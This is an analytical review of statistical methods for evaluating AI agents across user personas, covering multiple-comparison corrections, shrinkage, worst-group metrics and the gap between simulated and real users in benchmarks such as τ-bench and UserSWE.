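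The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of eight personas across 20 assistants makes 560 comparisons, and Astra's customer-service gap remains significant after correction, with a p-value of 0.003 even under the least favorable split. Whether DeepSeek's coding gap remains significant depends on the unreported split, because its p-value after correction for 300 comparisons could be anywhere from 0.005 to 1. Bonferroni's method is cautious, especially when comparisons overlap, as they do here. Holm's refinement finds at least as many significant differences with the same protection against false alarms.

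A confidence interval can also be corrected for multiple comparisons. Across all the mathematics results, the gap selected for Grok 4.6, between two student personas, was 8.04 points. Deng and colleagues report a simultaneous 95% interval of −0.77 to 16.85 points, which is wide enough to allow for the other comparisons. If that interval accounts for all 15 possible pairs of personas, an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 2 to 14 points. A reader who saw only the ordinary interval would wrongly conclude that the gap was well established.

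Counts of significant results can also mislead, because some results will be significant by chance. For the finance test, Deng and colleagues compare each of 11 client personas with the neutral user for 18 assistants and count the 95% intervals that lie entirely above or below zero. If personas had no effect, about five of these 198 intervals would fall below zero by chance. Only two do, one for a client who wants short answers and one for a client who wants reassurance. Deng and colleagues mention both when they argue that brevity is hard for assistants, but these two results don't support that claim. However, 76 intervals lie above zero, far more than chance would produce.

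The best protection against noise is to repeat a selected comparison with new conversations. Deng and colleagues did this when they chose their finance questions. In a first round, 176 of 361 questions showed a large gap, usually at least 30 points, between the best-served and worst-served clients for both assistants used in the selection. They ran these questions in two more rounds, and only 99 passed a test of whether the gap repeated. Some of the other 77 may have had real differences that the test missed, but many of the large gaps were probably due to chance.

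On the questions Deng and colleagues kept, the best and worst clients typically differed by 22 to 24 points. The researchers compare this gap with a difference of about five points between repeated runs of the same client, but chance alone produces a larger gap between the best and worst of many runs than between two runs. If two runs differ by five points on average, the best and worst of 12 would differ by about 14 by chance. The final test has 12 kinds of client, so if the selection rounds had about as many, with one run each, more than half of the typical gap could be noise.

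### How much of the spread is real

The best and worst categories are only two of the rows. A better summary is the variance between categories, which uses all of them and has a simple correction for chance. With k categories, success rates p₁ to p_k and an average rate of p̄, the estimate of the real variance is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j}$$

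The first term is the variance in the table. The second is the average squared standard error, which is the variance that chance would produce if all the true rates were equal. For PPDPP's haggling with the five traits, the terms are 0.0439 and 0.0035. The difference is 0.0404, so nearly all the spread is real. The square root of 0.0404 is 0.20, which means true success rates typically lie about 20 points from the average.

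The same calculation for the other haggling results, again assuming one conversation per user, gives:

| Study and agent | Users per trait | Variance in the table | Variance from chance | Estimated real spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, plain agent | 60 | 0.0103 | 0.0040 | 8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, PPDPP | 60 | 0.0439 | 0.0035 | 20 points |
| Yang and colleagues, PPDPP | 40 | 0.0356 | 0.0040 | 18 points |
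| Yang and colleagues, METRO | 40 | 0.0071 | 0.0060 | 3 points |

Yang and colleagues report METRO's average success rate as 0.58 ± 0.08, where 0.08 is the standard deviation across the five traits, not a margin of error. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation about that large, so METRO's success rates of 45% with conscientious sellers and 68% with agreeable ones are weak evidence that it does better with agreeable sellers. They also don't show that it does equally well with both, because each rate has a 95% interval of about ±15 points.

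An estimate of the real spread from only five categories is rough and can be negative. In the donation task, the four decision-making styles differed less for the PRINCIPLES agent than expected by chance (0.0023 against 0.0035). The sensible estimate of the real spread is then zero, though a small study can miss a moderate difference.

The two variances also show how far to trust each row. Shrinkage moves every measured rate toward the average:

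$$p_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \bar p + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(p_j-\bar p)$$

Here σ² is the variance from chance. Shrinkage changes the rates little if most of the spread is real, and a lot if most of it is noise. PPDPP's rates in the 2024 study ran from 31% to 76% and shrink to between 33% and 75%. METRO's ran from 45% to 68% and shrink to between 56% and 59%. On average, shrunken rates are closer to the true rates than measured ones are, particularly for the highest- and lowest-ranked categories.

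Shrinkage can hide a category of users that the agent really does fail, because it assumes that the categories broadly resemble one another and so pulls up that category's low rate. A developer who sees a very low rate in a small category should run more conversations in that category before relying on the shrunken figure.

### When failures count as turns

A gap in average turns can be largely a gap in success rates. In the donation task, Zhang and colleagues report 8.92 turns for open users and 9.78 for neurotic ones. If each failure counts as ten turns, the limit, the average is

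$$\text{average turns} = p\,t + (1-p) \times 10$$

where p is the success rate and t is the average length of the successful conversations. Solving for t gives

$$t_{\text{open}} = \frac{8.92 - 0.53\times 10}{0.47} \approx 7.7 \qquad t_{\text{neurotic}} = \frac{9.78 - 0.88\times 10}{0.12} \approx 8.2$$

The gap in successful conversations is about 0.5 turns, compared with 0.86 in the table. About three-quarters of the gap in the table arises because PPDPP persuaded fewer neurotic users. The rest may be noise, since PPDPP persuaded only about seven of the 60 neurotic users (12%). If the lengths of successful conversations have a standard deviation of 1.5 turns, the half-turn gap is less than one standard error.

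The turn limit also affects the result. If the limit were 20 and no more conversations succeeded, the gap in average turns between open and neurotic users would be 4.4 instead of 0.86, even though PPDPP had done nothing differently. The extra turns would probably lead to some more successes, but the average would still depend heavily on the limit the researchers chose.

Haggling doesn't fit this rule, even when the seller isn't neurotic. For agreeable, analytical and directive sellers, the rule implies that successful negotiations took only about two exchanges, which is implausibly short.

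Yang and colleagues define average turns in almost the same words but evidently calculated it differently. They limit conversations to eight exchanges, and the plain agent reached a deal with one of 40 neurotic sellers. If failures counted as eight, the average would be at least 7.8. The reported average is exactly 7.00, so it must be the length of the one successful conversation.

The overall averages support this. An average over successes should match the average of the five traits' figures when each trait is weighted by its number of successes. For the plain agent's haggling, weighting the traits equally gives 6.35 turns, while weighting them by successes gives 5.89, the overall figure that Yang and colleagues report. In the donation results of Zhang and colleagues, equal weighting gives 9.24 and weighting by successes gives 9.03. The reported 9.20 is closer to the equally weighted figure,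 as expected if the average includes failures.

The two papers' turn figures are therefore not comparable, and the rule for counting failed conversations can reverse a ranking. In the donation task, METRO averaged 4.76 turns and the plain agent 4.56, and Yang and colleagues describe longer conversations as a trade-off of METRO's approach. But METRO persuaded 78% of donors, compared with 62% for the plain agent. If each failure counts as eight turns, METRO has the lower average, at 5.5 turns to the plain agent's 5.9.

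Averaging conversation length only over successes puts the more successful agent at a disadvantage. The donors whom only METRO persuaded were probably harder to persuade, and such donors take longer. The plain agent failed with them, so they don't raise its average. The same bias can make an agent look quick with the users it serves worst, if it succeeds only with the easiest of them.

Researchers can avoid the choice by reporting the share of conversations that have succeeded by each exchange. If S_k is that share after k exchanges and failures count as the limit of ten, then

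$$\text{average turns} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} (1 - S_k)$$

so the shares contain everything in the average and also show whether a category is slow or simply unsuccessful. Two categories with 40% success after ten exchanges could be at 35% and 5% after five, and the difference would matter a great deal to an impatient user.

Long conversations also tend to involve hard tasks. In the mathematics test, Deng and colleagues scored how well tutors met students' wishes, such as a preference for hints over full solutions. The score averaged 84.9 in conversations with two tutor replies and 71.0 in those with five or more. When they compared conversations with the same tutor on the same problem and adjusted for persona, the difference fell from 13.9 points to 1.8 (interval 0.3 to 3.2). Most of the apparent harm from long conversations was therefore due to differences in the problems and students involved.

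## How an average hides badly served users

An agent's average success rate depends on how well it serves each kind of user and on how many users of each kind the test includes. More conversations make the average more precise, but they don't separate these two influences. If persona category j makes up a share w of the users, and the agent succeeds with a proportion p of them, the average is

$$\bar p = \sum_j w_j\, p_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

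### The weights are a choice

In the haggling test by Zhang and colleagues, the five personality traits carry equal weight, and PPDPP, the agent with a trained planner, averages 0.58. Suppose instead that agreeable sellers (0.40) and neurotic ones (0.31) each make up 35% of the population, and open (0.76), extraverted (0.74) and conscientious ones (0.69) 10% each:

$$0.35\,(0.40+0.31) + 0.10\,(0.76+0.74+0.69) = 0.47$$

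The agent is the same, but its average is 11 points lower. Depending on the weights, the average could be anything from 31% to 76%. Moving a tenth of the users from the open category to the neurotic one lowers the average by a tenth of the 45-point gap between the two categories, or 4.5 points. The weights would make no difference if the agent served everyone equally well.

The weights also affect how large an improvement appears. With equal weights, the planner raises the average over the five traits from 0.45 for the plain agent to 0.58. With the second set of weights, it raises the average only from 0.41 to 0.47. For a population split evenly between agreeable and neurotic sellers, the planner brings no gain.

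An agent can serve a small group of users very badly without much effect on its average success rate. If its success rate with 5% of users falls from 80% to zero, the average drops by four percentage points.

### A better average and a wider gap

Overall, PPDPP's success rate was 14 points higher than the plain agent's, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served personality types grew from 25 points to 45. The planner added 25 points with conscientious sellers, 23 with open ones and 16 with extraverted ones, but brought no clear gain with agreeable or neurotic ones. Anyone who saw only the average would expect the planner to help with agreeable and neurotic sellers too.

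Averaging over agents can also hide gaps, because different agents serve different users badly. In the customer-service tasks of Deng and colleagues, the best-served and worst-served categories differ by nine points when averaged across all 20 assistants. For GPT-6 Astra alone, two of the categories differ by 23 points, so a company that deploys one assistant needs the results for that assistant.

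### Combinations that single-attribute tables miss

Many studies report one attribute at a time. Suppose two invented agents serve users who are either patient or impatient and either clear or vague:

| Users | Share of users | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and clear | 45% | 90% | 93.3% |
| Patient and vague | 25% | 85% | 79% |
| Impatient and clear | 25% | 85% | 79% |
| Impatient and vague | 5% | 40% | 70% |
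| All patient users | 70% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| All impatient users | 30% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All clear users | 70% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| All vague users | 30% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 85% | 85% |

Agent A fails 60% of the users who are both impatient and vague, twice as many as agent B. These users are rare, so they have little influence on the rows for impatience and vagueness. A study that published only the last five rows would show no difference between the agents.

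Zhang and colleagues' table has the same limitation, because it has no rows for the 20 combinations of trait and decision-making style. PPDPP's success rates with neurotic and analytical sellers were 27 and 21 points below its average of 58%. If these two disadvantages add together, its success rate with sellers who are both neurotic and analytical would be about 10%. The true figure could be higher or lower. In customer service, Shim and colleagues found that most pairs of difficult behaviors did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

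*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examines a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors differed substantially between groups defined by both age and race, in ways that separate breakdowns by age and by race didn't reveal.

Reporting every combination is also difficult, because the number of combinations grows quickly and each contains fewer users. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives an example from a standard dataset of almost 49,000 people, where many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. Analysts often drop such small groups to avoid noise, which hides some of the people most likely to be badly served.

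### The usual test user and the usual real user

An average would be more useful if it weighted each type of user by its share of the agent's real users. Researchers seldom know these shares, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how common their personas are.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, did measure this for coding agents. They took 13,530 sessions in which developers changed code with the help of a commercial assistant. A language model labeled each opening message by whether it described the problem clearly and whether it suggested a cause:

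| Description of the problem | No cause suggested | Correct cause | Mistaken cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 53.0% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| Vague | 22.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The remaining 1.4% fit none of these classes. According to Wu and colleagues, most benchmarks simulate a user who is clear and right about the cause of the bug. Real users start that way in only 19% of sessions and stay that way for five consecutive turns in fewer than 1%. The most common type of real developer is also clear but offers no diagnosis, so the usual simulated user is unrealistic mainly because it knows the cause.

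To see how much this matters, Wu and colleagues had four agents fix the same 50 bugs with two simulated users. One was always clear and correct. The other changed style from turn to turn, as developers did in the real sessions. An agent scored 1 for a fix in the first turn, 0.8 in the second and so on down to 0.2 in the fifth, and 0 if it failed. (A turn in which it changed no code counted as half a turn.)

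| Agent | Always clear and correct | Realistic mix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Three of the four models did better with the idealized user. Opus and Astra scored almost the same with that user, but Opus led by nine points with the realistic one. The paper gives no margins of error for these comparisons, and with 50 tasks the smaller differences could be due to chance.

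The share of vague openings can even determine which agent ranks higher. In the full benchmark of 72 tasks, 17 open with a vague description, which is close to the real share. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.66 on tasks with clear openings and 0.39 on those with vague ones, while DeepSeek scored 0.52 and 0.60. Fable leads overall, 0.59 to 0.54, but DeepSeek would lead if more than about 39% of openings were vague. A company whose customers describe bugs less precisely than these developers might therefore prefer DeepSeek.

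This crossover point is very rough because it is based on 17 tasks and on the two agents with the largest and smallest differences of the eleven tested. DeepSeek also did worse with the realistic user in the other experiment, so its advantage with vague openings may be luck.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents with users who change their goals partway through. In the paper's breakdown by persona, an impatient, business-focused persona has 69 of the 201 tasks, and four others have between 31 and 34 each. Rana and colleagues say these weights reflect how often such users contact support, but they cite no data, and they suggest more even coverage as a future improvement.

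The agents' scores, which give partial credit, ranged from 0.43 with a suspicious persona to 0.58 with a curious one. The average is 0.52 when weighted by tasks and 0.51 when every persona counts equally. The choice of weighting hardly matters here because the impatient persona scored close to the average. A larger problem is that the tasks aren't matched across personas, so the suspicious persona's score may be lower because its tasks were harder.

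Even proportions measured from usage logs can mislead, because the logs don't include people who have given up on the agent. If impatient users leave because of bad service, they make up a smaller share of the next year's logs, and the average rises even though the agent serves nobody better. Li, Namkoong and Xia point to research on this feedback loop.

### What to report besides the average

The table uses four measures to summarize the haggling success rates by trait, weighting each trait equally. The third agent is invented and reaches a deal with 31% of sellers with each trait.

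| Measure | Plain agent | PPDPP | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 45% | 58% | 31% |
| Worst-category success rate | 33% | 31% | 31% |
| Mean of the worst two-fifths | 36% | 35.5% | 31% |
| Gap between best and worst | 25 points | 45 points | 0 points |

**The gap** measures unequal treatment most directly and is useful as a warning, but trying to minimize it can be harmful. For example, the invented agent has the smallest gap of the three, yet no kind of seller is better off with it than with PPDPP.

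Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for narrowing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this is common in practice. They describe a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first make it more cautious with Black patients, which finds more of their cancers. Once further gains would reduce accuracy too much, the developers can still shrink the gap by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples of two popular fairness toolkits and found that both narrowed gaps partly by lowering results for the better-served group. This loss is not visible in reports that give only the difference between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose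 setting a minimum rate that the system must reach for every group.

Lum and colleagues show that noise inflates every common measure of differences between groups, including the gap. They warn that an exaggerated gap may lead developers to retrain a system in a way that makes it worse for everyone.

Serving other users worse can't raise the **worst-category success rate**, and a developer can compare this rate directly with a minimum standard. Li, Namkoong and Xia connect this kind of measure with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social arrangements should do as much as possible for the worst-off group.

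The minimum score is noisy and tends to fall as researchers add categories. It also gives a persona representing 1% of users as much influence as one representing 30%. A test designer could invent a customer so hostile that no agent could help, and that customer would determine every agent's score. The minimum also doesn't reflect improvements for users outside the worst-served group. PPDPP's minimum is slightly below the plain agent's, despite large gains with three of the five traits.

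An agent's worst category may also be one in which no agent could do well. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction models, describes this problem for patient groups whose best achievable score is lower. One remedy is to compare each agent with the best result any agent has achieved in that category. In UserSWE, Fable was 0.02 below the best agent on tasks with clear openings but 0.22 below on tasks with vague ones. Tasks with vague openings may be harder, but that alone doesn't explain why Fable fell so far behind.

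**The mean of the worst fifth.** This is a compromise between the average and the minimum. Starting with the worst-served category, one adds the next worst until the total reaches a fifth of all users, then takes the average success rate of that fifth. For a general share α, Li, Namkoong and Xia's measure, expressed in success rates, is

$$T_\alpha = \min_q \sum_j q_j\,p_j, \qquad 0 \le q_j \le \frac{w_j}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_j q_j = 1$$

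Here q is the makeup of a group of users. The limit on q ensures that the group contains no more users from a category than the population does. Every group that makes up at least a share α of the population has an expected success rate of at least T, whatever its mix of categories.

The worst fifth of users is the worst category when there are five equal categories, but when the sizes differ, rare users count in proportion to their numbers. For agents A and B above, the worst fifth consists of the 5% who are impatient and vague plus 15% from the next worst categories. Agent A scores 73.75% on this group and agent B scores 76.75%, a difference of three points, compared with 30 points for the worst category alone. Whether this weighting is an advantage depends on how serious a failure is. The three-point difference may be a reasonable measure for a shop, but a medical service should probably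 look at the 30-point difference.

The choice of a fifth is arbitrary. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting α to the size of the smallest group that matters, which was 5% in the warfarin data. Another option is to choose an acceptable success rate and find how large a group must be before the agent is sure to reach it. For PPDPP and a rate of 50%, the group must contain 68% of users, so a group of two-thirds of all sellers could still reach a deal less than half the time.

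Averaging scores across several of the worst-performing groups also reduces noise. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), an image-recognition benchmark, recommends using the mean score of the three worst groups when there are many small groups. With 64 groups, choosing models by this measure almost always led to fairer results.

*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) tests agents that operate a phone for simulated users who differ in the content of their apps rather than in personality. It reports the all-success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes for every user, which is a stricter measure than the average success rate. One agent, MAI-UI, had an average success rate of 53.4% but an all-success rate of 25.8%.

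The all-success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes for every user, can reveal failures that success rates by category miss, since two users may each complete half their tasks but fail at different ones. Fine-tuning another agent on examples raised its average success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%, but its all-success rate fell from 22.5% to 20%. However, the all-success rate falls as researchers add users, and chance failures lower it even when an agent serves everyone equally well. An agent with a 90% chance of completing any task for any user would complete only 43% of tasks for all of eight users.

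All these measures also depend on what counts as success. In Deng and colleagues' customer-service tasks, customers who doubted themselves had the highest average task score of any persona (79 out of 100) but the lowest score for having their needs met (37). The agents usually finished the task without checking the fact the customer was worried about. In the coding tasks, 44% of the conversations that produced a working program left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. The figure was 22% for a detail-oriented professional and 67% for a user who wanted plain language. Li and colleagues, who tested agents that operate a web browser, similarly found that users could be dissatisfied with completed tasks and satisfied with failed ones.

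A full table can include both kinds of score for each category, along with its share of users and number of conversations. Readers can then apply their own weights and calculate any of the other measures. Lum and colleagues object that people can't compare many agents across dozens of groups by eye, so a table that large also needs a summary. The average and the worst-category success rate work well together because the average reflects improvements for most users and the worst-category rate shows whether any category is below an acceptable minimum.

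## Whether results from simulated users hold for real people

Almost every gap between user types described so far comes from conversations with simulated users. A developer who changes an agent because it fails "impatient" simulated users needs to know whether real impatient people have the same trouble.

### The case for simulation

People with a particular personality are hard to recruit in large numbers. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 290 American crowdworkers a personality questionnaire, and only 25 scored low on agreeableness. If disagreeable people are equally rare elsewhere, a team would have to screen about 4,500 people to find the roughly 390 needed to detect a ten-point gap. In the same study, simulated users with low agreeableness took no more effort to create than any others, and the researchers generated 2,000 simulated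 conversations.

Simulation also makes it easy to test different personas on the same task. A person who has just returned a water bottle through an agent knows what it will ask next time, so she can't repeat the task as a beginner. A simulated user starts afresh each time, so researchers can run one task with a dozen personas and later repeat it on an updated agent.

### Real customers with the same tasks

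Seshadri and colleagues had people play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, with a GPT-4o agent. To grade the tasks by difficulty, they had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task. They grouped the tasks by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and took three tasks from each of the six groups. They removed names and hints of personality from the instructions and asked participants to converse as they normally would. Each person did four of the 18 tasks. Each age group within a dialect or country had about 40 people, except for the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), who numbered only 22.

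| Age of American participants | Success rate: Standard American English | Success rate: AAVE | Calibration error in points: Standard American English | Calibration error in points: AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The 11-point gap between the two American dialects is unlikely to be chance. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English (p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. The size of that larger gap is uncertain because the 22 AAVE speakers in this age group contributed only about 88 conversations. Even if those conversations were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 6 to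 31 points.

In the other three countries, where all participants were under 35, the agent succeeded with 46.2% of Indians, 43.7% of Nigerians and 43.5% of Kenyans. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. With about 160 conversations per country, the six-point gap between Kenyans and young speakers of Standard American English is only about one standard error.

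Dialect may not be the whole explanation for the American gap. All the speakers of Standard American English were White, all the AAVE speakers were Black, and participants described their own dialect, so the comparison can't separate the wording of their messages from other differences between the groups. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25% of those with Standard American English speakers. It left out a necessary action at similar rates (23% and 18.5%). So it seems to have recognized what AAVE speakers wanted done but more often got the specifics wrong.

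### Calibration between simulated and real users

The calibration errors in the table measure how well simulated users predict the agent's success with people. Seshadri and colleagues compare the two success rates at each level of difficulty and average the differences:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here s is the success rate at level i, and w is the share of the human conversations at that level. For all American participants together, the error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on the tasks it never completed with simulated customers, and with only 39% on the tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation. Outside the United States, the error was 15.6 points for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians.

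Such errors can cancel out in an average. The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks is 50% by design. Speakers of Standard American English had almost the same average, 50.6%, although the simulation was wrong by nearly 12 points at a typical level of difficulty. The errors didn't cancel out for AAVE speakers, whose success rate was about 11 points below the simulated one. That gap accounts for roughly half of their calibration error of 20.3. The simulation was less accurate for AAVE speakers largely because the agent served them worse, a problem that the simulated results didn't show.

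Politeness doesn't seem to explain the difference between the groups. Simulated customers used polite words in 39% of their messages and asked questions in 19%, both about twice as often as real people did. But speakers of the two dialects used polite words at almost the same rate (19% and 20%) and wrote messages of about the same length.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried two changes to the simulated customer's prompt. A limit on polite words lowered the calibration error by about five points for AAVE speakers but raised it by two for speakers of Standard American English. The limit may have worked mainly by lowering the simulated customer's overall success rate to 46.7%, closer to the rates of the groups the agent served worse. The second change gave the simulated customer a typical name and a home city from one of the three other countries. The error fell by eight points for Indians,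 hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by nine points for Kenyans.

Small changes in these figures may mean little. With 40 people in a group, each level of difficulty has about 27 conversations, so even a perfect simulation would show a calibration error of seven or eight points by chance. The levels are also unreliable, because each task's level depends on only five runs. If someone repeated those runs with the same prompt, a task with an even chance of success would change level three times in four. Chance may therefore explain some of the changes seen with the less polite customer, where 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, which Seshadri and colleagues attribute to the prompt. Some of the tasks that failed all five simulated runs also did so by chance, so a better result with people was to be expected.

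Conversations with people also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Some of the human errors probably come from the experiment. A participant who skips a line of the instructions fails the task, whereas real customers seldom forget what they came for. But they do misunderstand questions or answer only half of them, and a robust agent should cope with that.

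### Too cooperative and too uniform

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the behavior of people and simulated users in more detail. They recruited 451 Americans to bring all 165 original τ-bench tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.2, with three human conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customer roles.

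Their index of likeness runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components. Four concern behavior, such as the style of messages and the reaction when something goes wrong. The other two are the customer's ratings of the agent and the calibration error. For each behavior, the score compares its frequency among people, H, with its frequency in the model's messages, M:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100$$

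For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, for a score of only 7. Polite words appeared in 15% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 48.

| Customer | Style | Information given | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error (points) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
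| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score of the 31 models, but it scored well below the 92.7 for people compared with one another. The gap is largest in style. GPT-4o's writing was very unlike a person's, yet its calibration score was close to the human figure, so a simulated user can predict success fairly well without writing like a person. The comparison slightly favors the models, because their success rates are averaged over three runs and are therefore less noisy than those of a single batch of people.

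Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. One participant who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for his name and zip code with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full, grateful sentences and finished in three. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people and up to 77.8% of simulated customers, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. The real difference may be larger, since Zhou and colleagues discarded participants who had not followed their instructions well.

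These results cast doubt on using the neutral simulated user as a baseline. Tests with personas often treat brevity as a difficult trait, but nearly a third of the messages from ordinary people had three words or fewer. A "terse" simulated user may therefore resemble the typical customer more closely than a neutral one does. If so, tests with neutral users overestimate how often agents succeed with real people, and part of the drop in success with terse users corrects that overestimate.

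Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated customers were too uniform. This uniformity matters a lot when comparing user types, but the index measures it poorly. Because the index mostly compares averages, a model could score well by behaving like the average person in every conversation.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix these faults by changing the prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer although the prompt had asked for more. The overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. They call this a small initial experiment that doesn't rule out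 the possibility that a better prompt would work.

Participants' judgments of success often differed from τ-bench's scores. Participants judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. In a third of those it scored as successes, they thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Neither measure is fully reliable, because the benchmark may score an acceptable alternative as a failure, and a customer, who can't see the database, may be satisfied with a change that the agent never made.

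### Personality in people and in simulations

None of this tests whether personality has the same effect on people as personas have on simulated users. Cohen and colleagues compared the two directly. In two of their scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the agent has a reason to conceal something, such as that a product is unsuitable. They varied the agent's warmth, expertise, adaptability, sensitivity to the user's beliefs, and transparency, which meant showing the user some of its reasoning. In the simulations, GPT-4o played both sides, and the simulated users were high or low in extraversion and agreeableness.

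In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidates' personality mattered most. Extraverted candidates had warmer conversations, and agreeable ones negotiated worse terms. With real people, the agent's traits, especially its transparency, mattered more than the candidates' personality. Extraversion still had moderate effects, but agreeableness had only minor ones.

The contrast was less clear in the scenarios with concealment, where transparency was already important in the simulations. But transparency could have opposite effects with simulated users and with people. When a sales agent showed its reasoning, a language model judging the conversations rated the agent less truthful with simulated customers and more truthful with people. The people themselves rated it less truthful.

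This is weak evidence that agreeableness matters little in people, because only nine of the 116 participants in the hiring scenarios scored low on it. Extraversion allows a fairer comparison, with 42 high scorers and 74 low ones. But participants counted as high or low depending on which side of the scale's midpoint they fell, while the simulated candidates were told to be clearly one or the other. That alone would probably make the effect larger in simulation. The statistical method also doesn't test whether individual effects are significant.

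Other research suggests that simulations exaggerate effects. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced most of the main effects but made them two to three times as large. The jersey disputes that Kwon and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since agreeableness clearly lowered scores only in the models.

The choice of model also affected how combative the characters were. People answered a non-competitive message with a threat or an appeal to rules 23% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o mini and 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Personality made little difference to these rates, so a "disagreeable" persona in one model could be milder than an ordinary character in another. But these people were arguing with each other, and they may behave differently with an AI agent.

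The most encouraging results come from Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*. Their agent watches a user play a cooking game and gives advice. They observed 45 people and compared differences between groups of people with differences between simulated personas. If a behavior changes by x from one group of people to another, and by y between the corresponding personas, the similarity is

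$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|}$$

| Contrast | Behavior | People | Simulated users | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants step-by-step help → few interruptions | Messages that ask for guidance | 47.9% → 20.8% | 44.1% → 17.9% | 0.98 |
| High → low trust in AI | Messages that dispute the agent's claims | 8.7% → 30.1% | 9.3% → 36.7% | 0.88 |
| High → low trust in AI | Suggestions followed | 32.3% → 24.3% | 32.9% → 20.1% | 0.77 |
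| Beginner → experienced | Task success | 50.0% → 79.3% | 25.0% → 100.0% | 0.56 |
| Cautious → fast | Efficiency | 73.7% → 76.0% | 9.9% → 11.5% | 0.82 |
| Cautious → fast | Cooking stations in use at once | 0.214 → 0.213 | 0.129 → 0.180 | 0.00 |

The result for guidance is the most convincing, because people stated their preference before they played and then behaved much as the personas did. The trust results are partly circular. A language model sorted people into high and low trust by reading their conversations, so people who disputed the agent's claims were likely to be placed in the low-trust group. The similarity of 0.82 for efficiency is weak evidence, since the difference among people was only two points and simulated users were far less efficient overall. The exaggeration appears again for skill, although the human figures for skill compare the same people's first and last unassisted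 games.

Simulated users also talked far more than real people. They replied to 79% of the agent's messages within a short time, while people replied to 2%. Even with time measured the same way for both, simulated users spoke 30 times as often. Zheng and colleagues classified 63,512 simulated messages but only 154 human ones, so the human percentages for conversation are probably rough.

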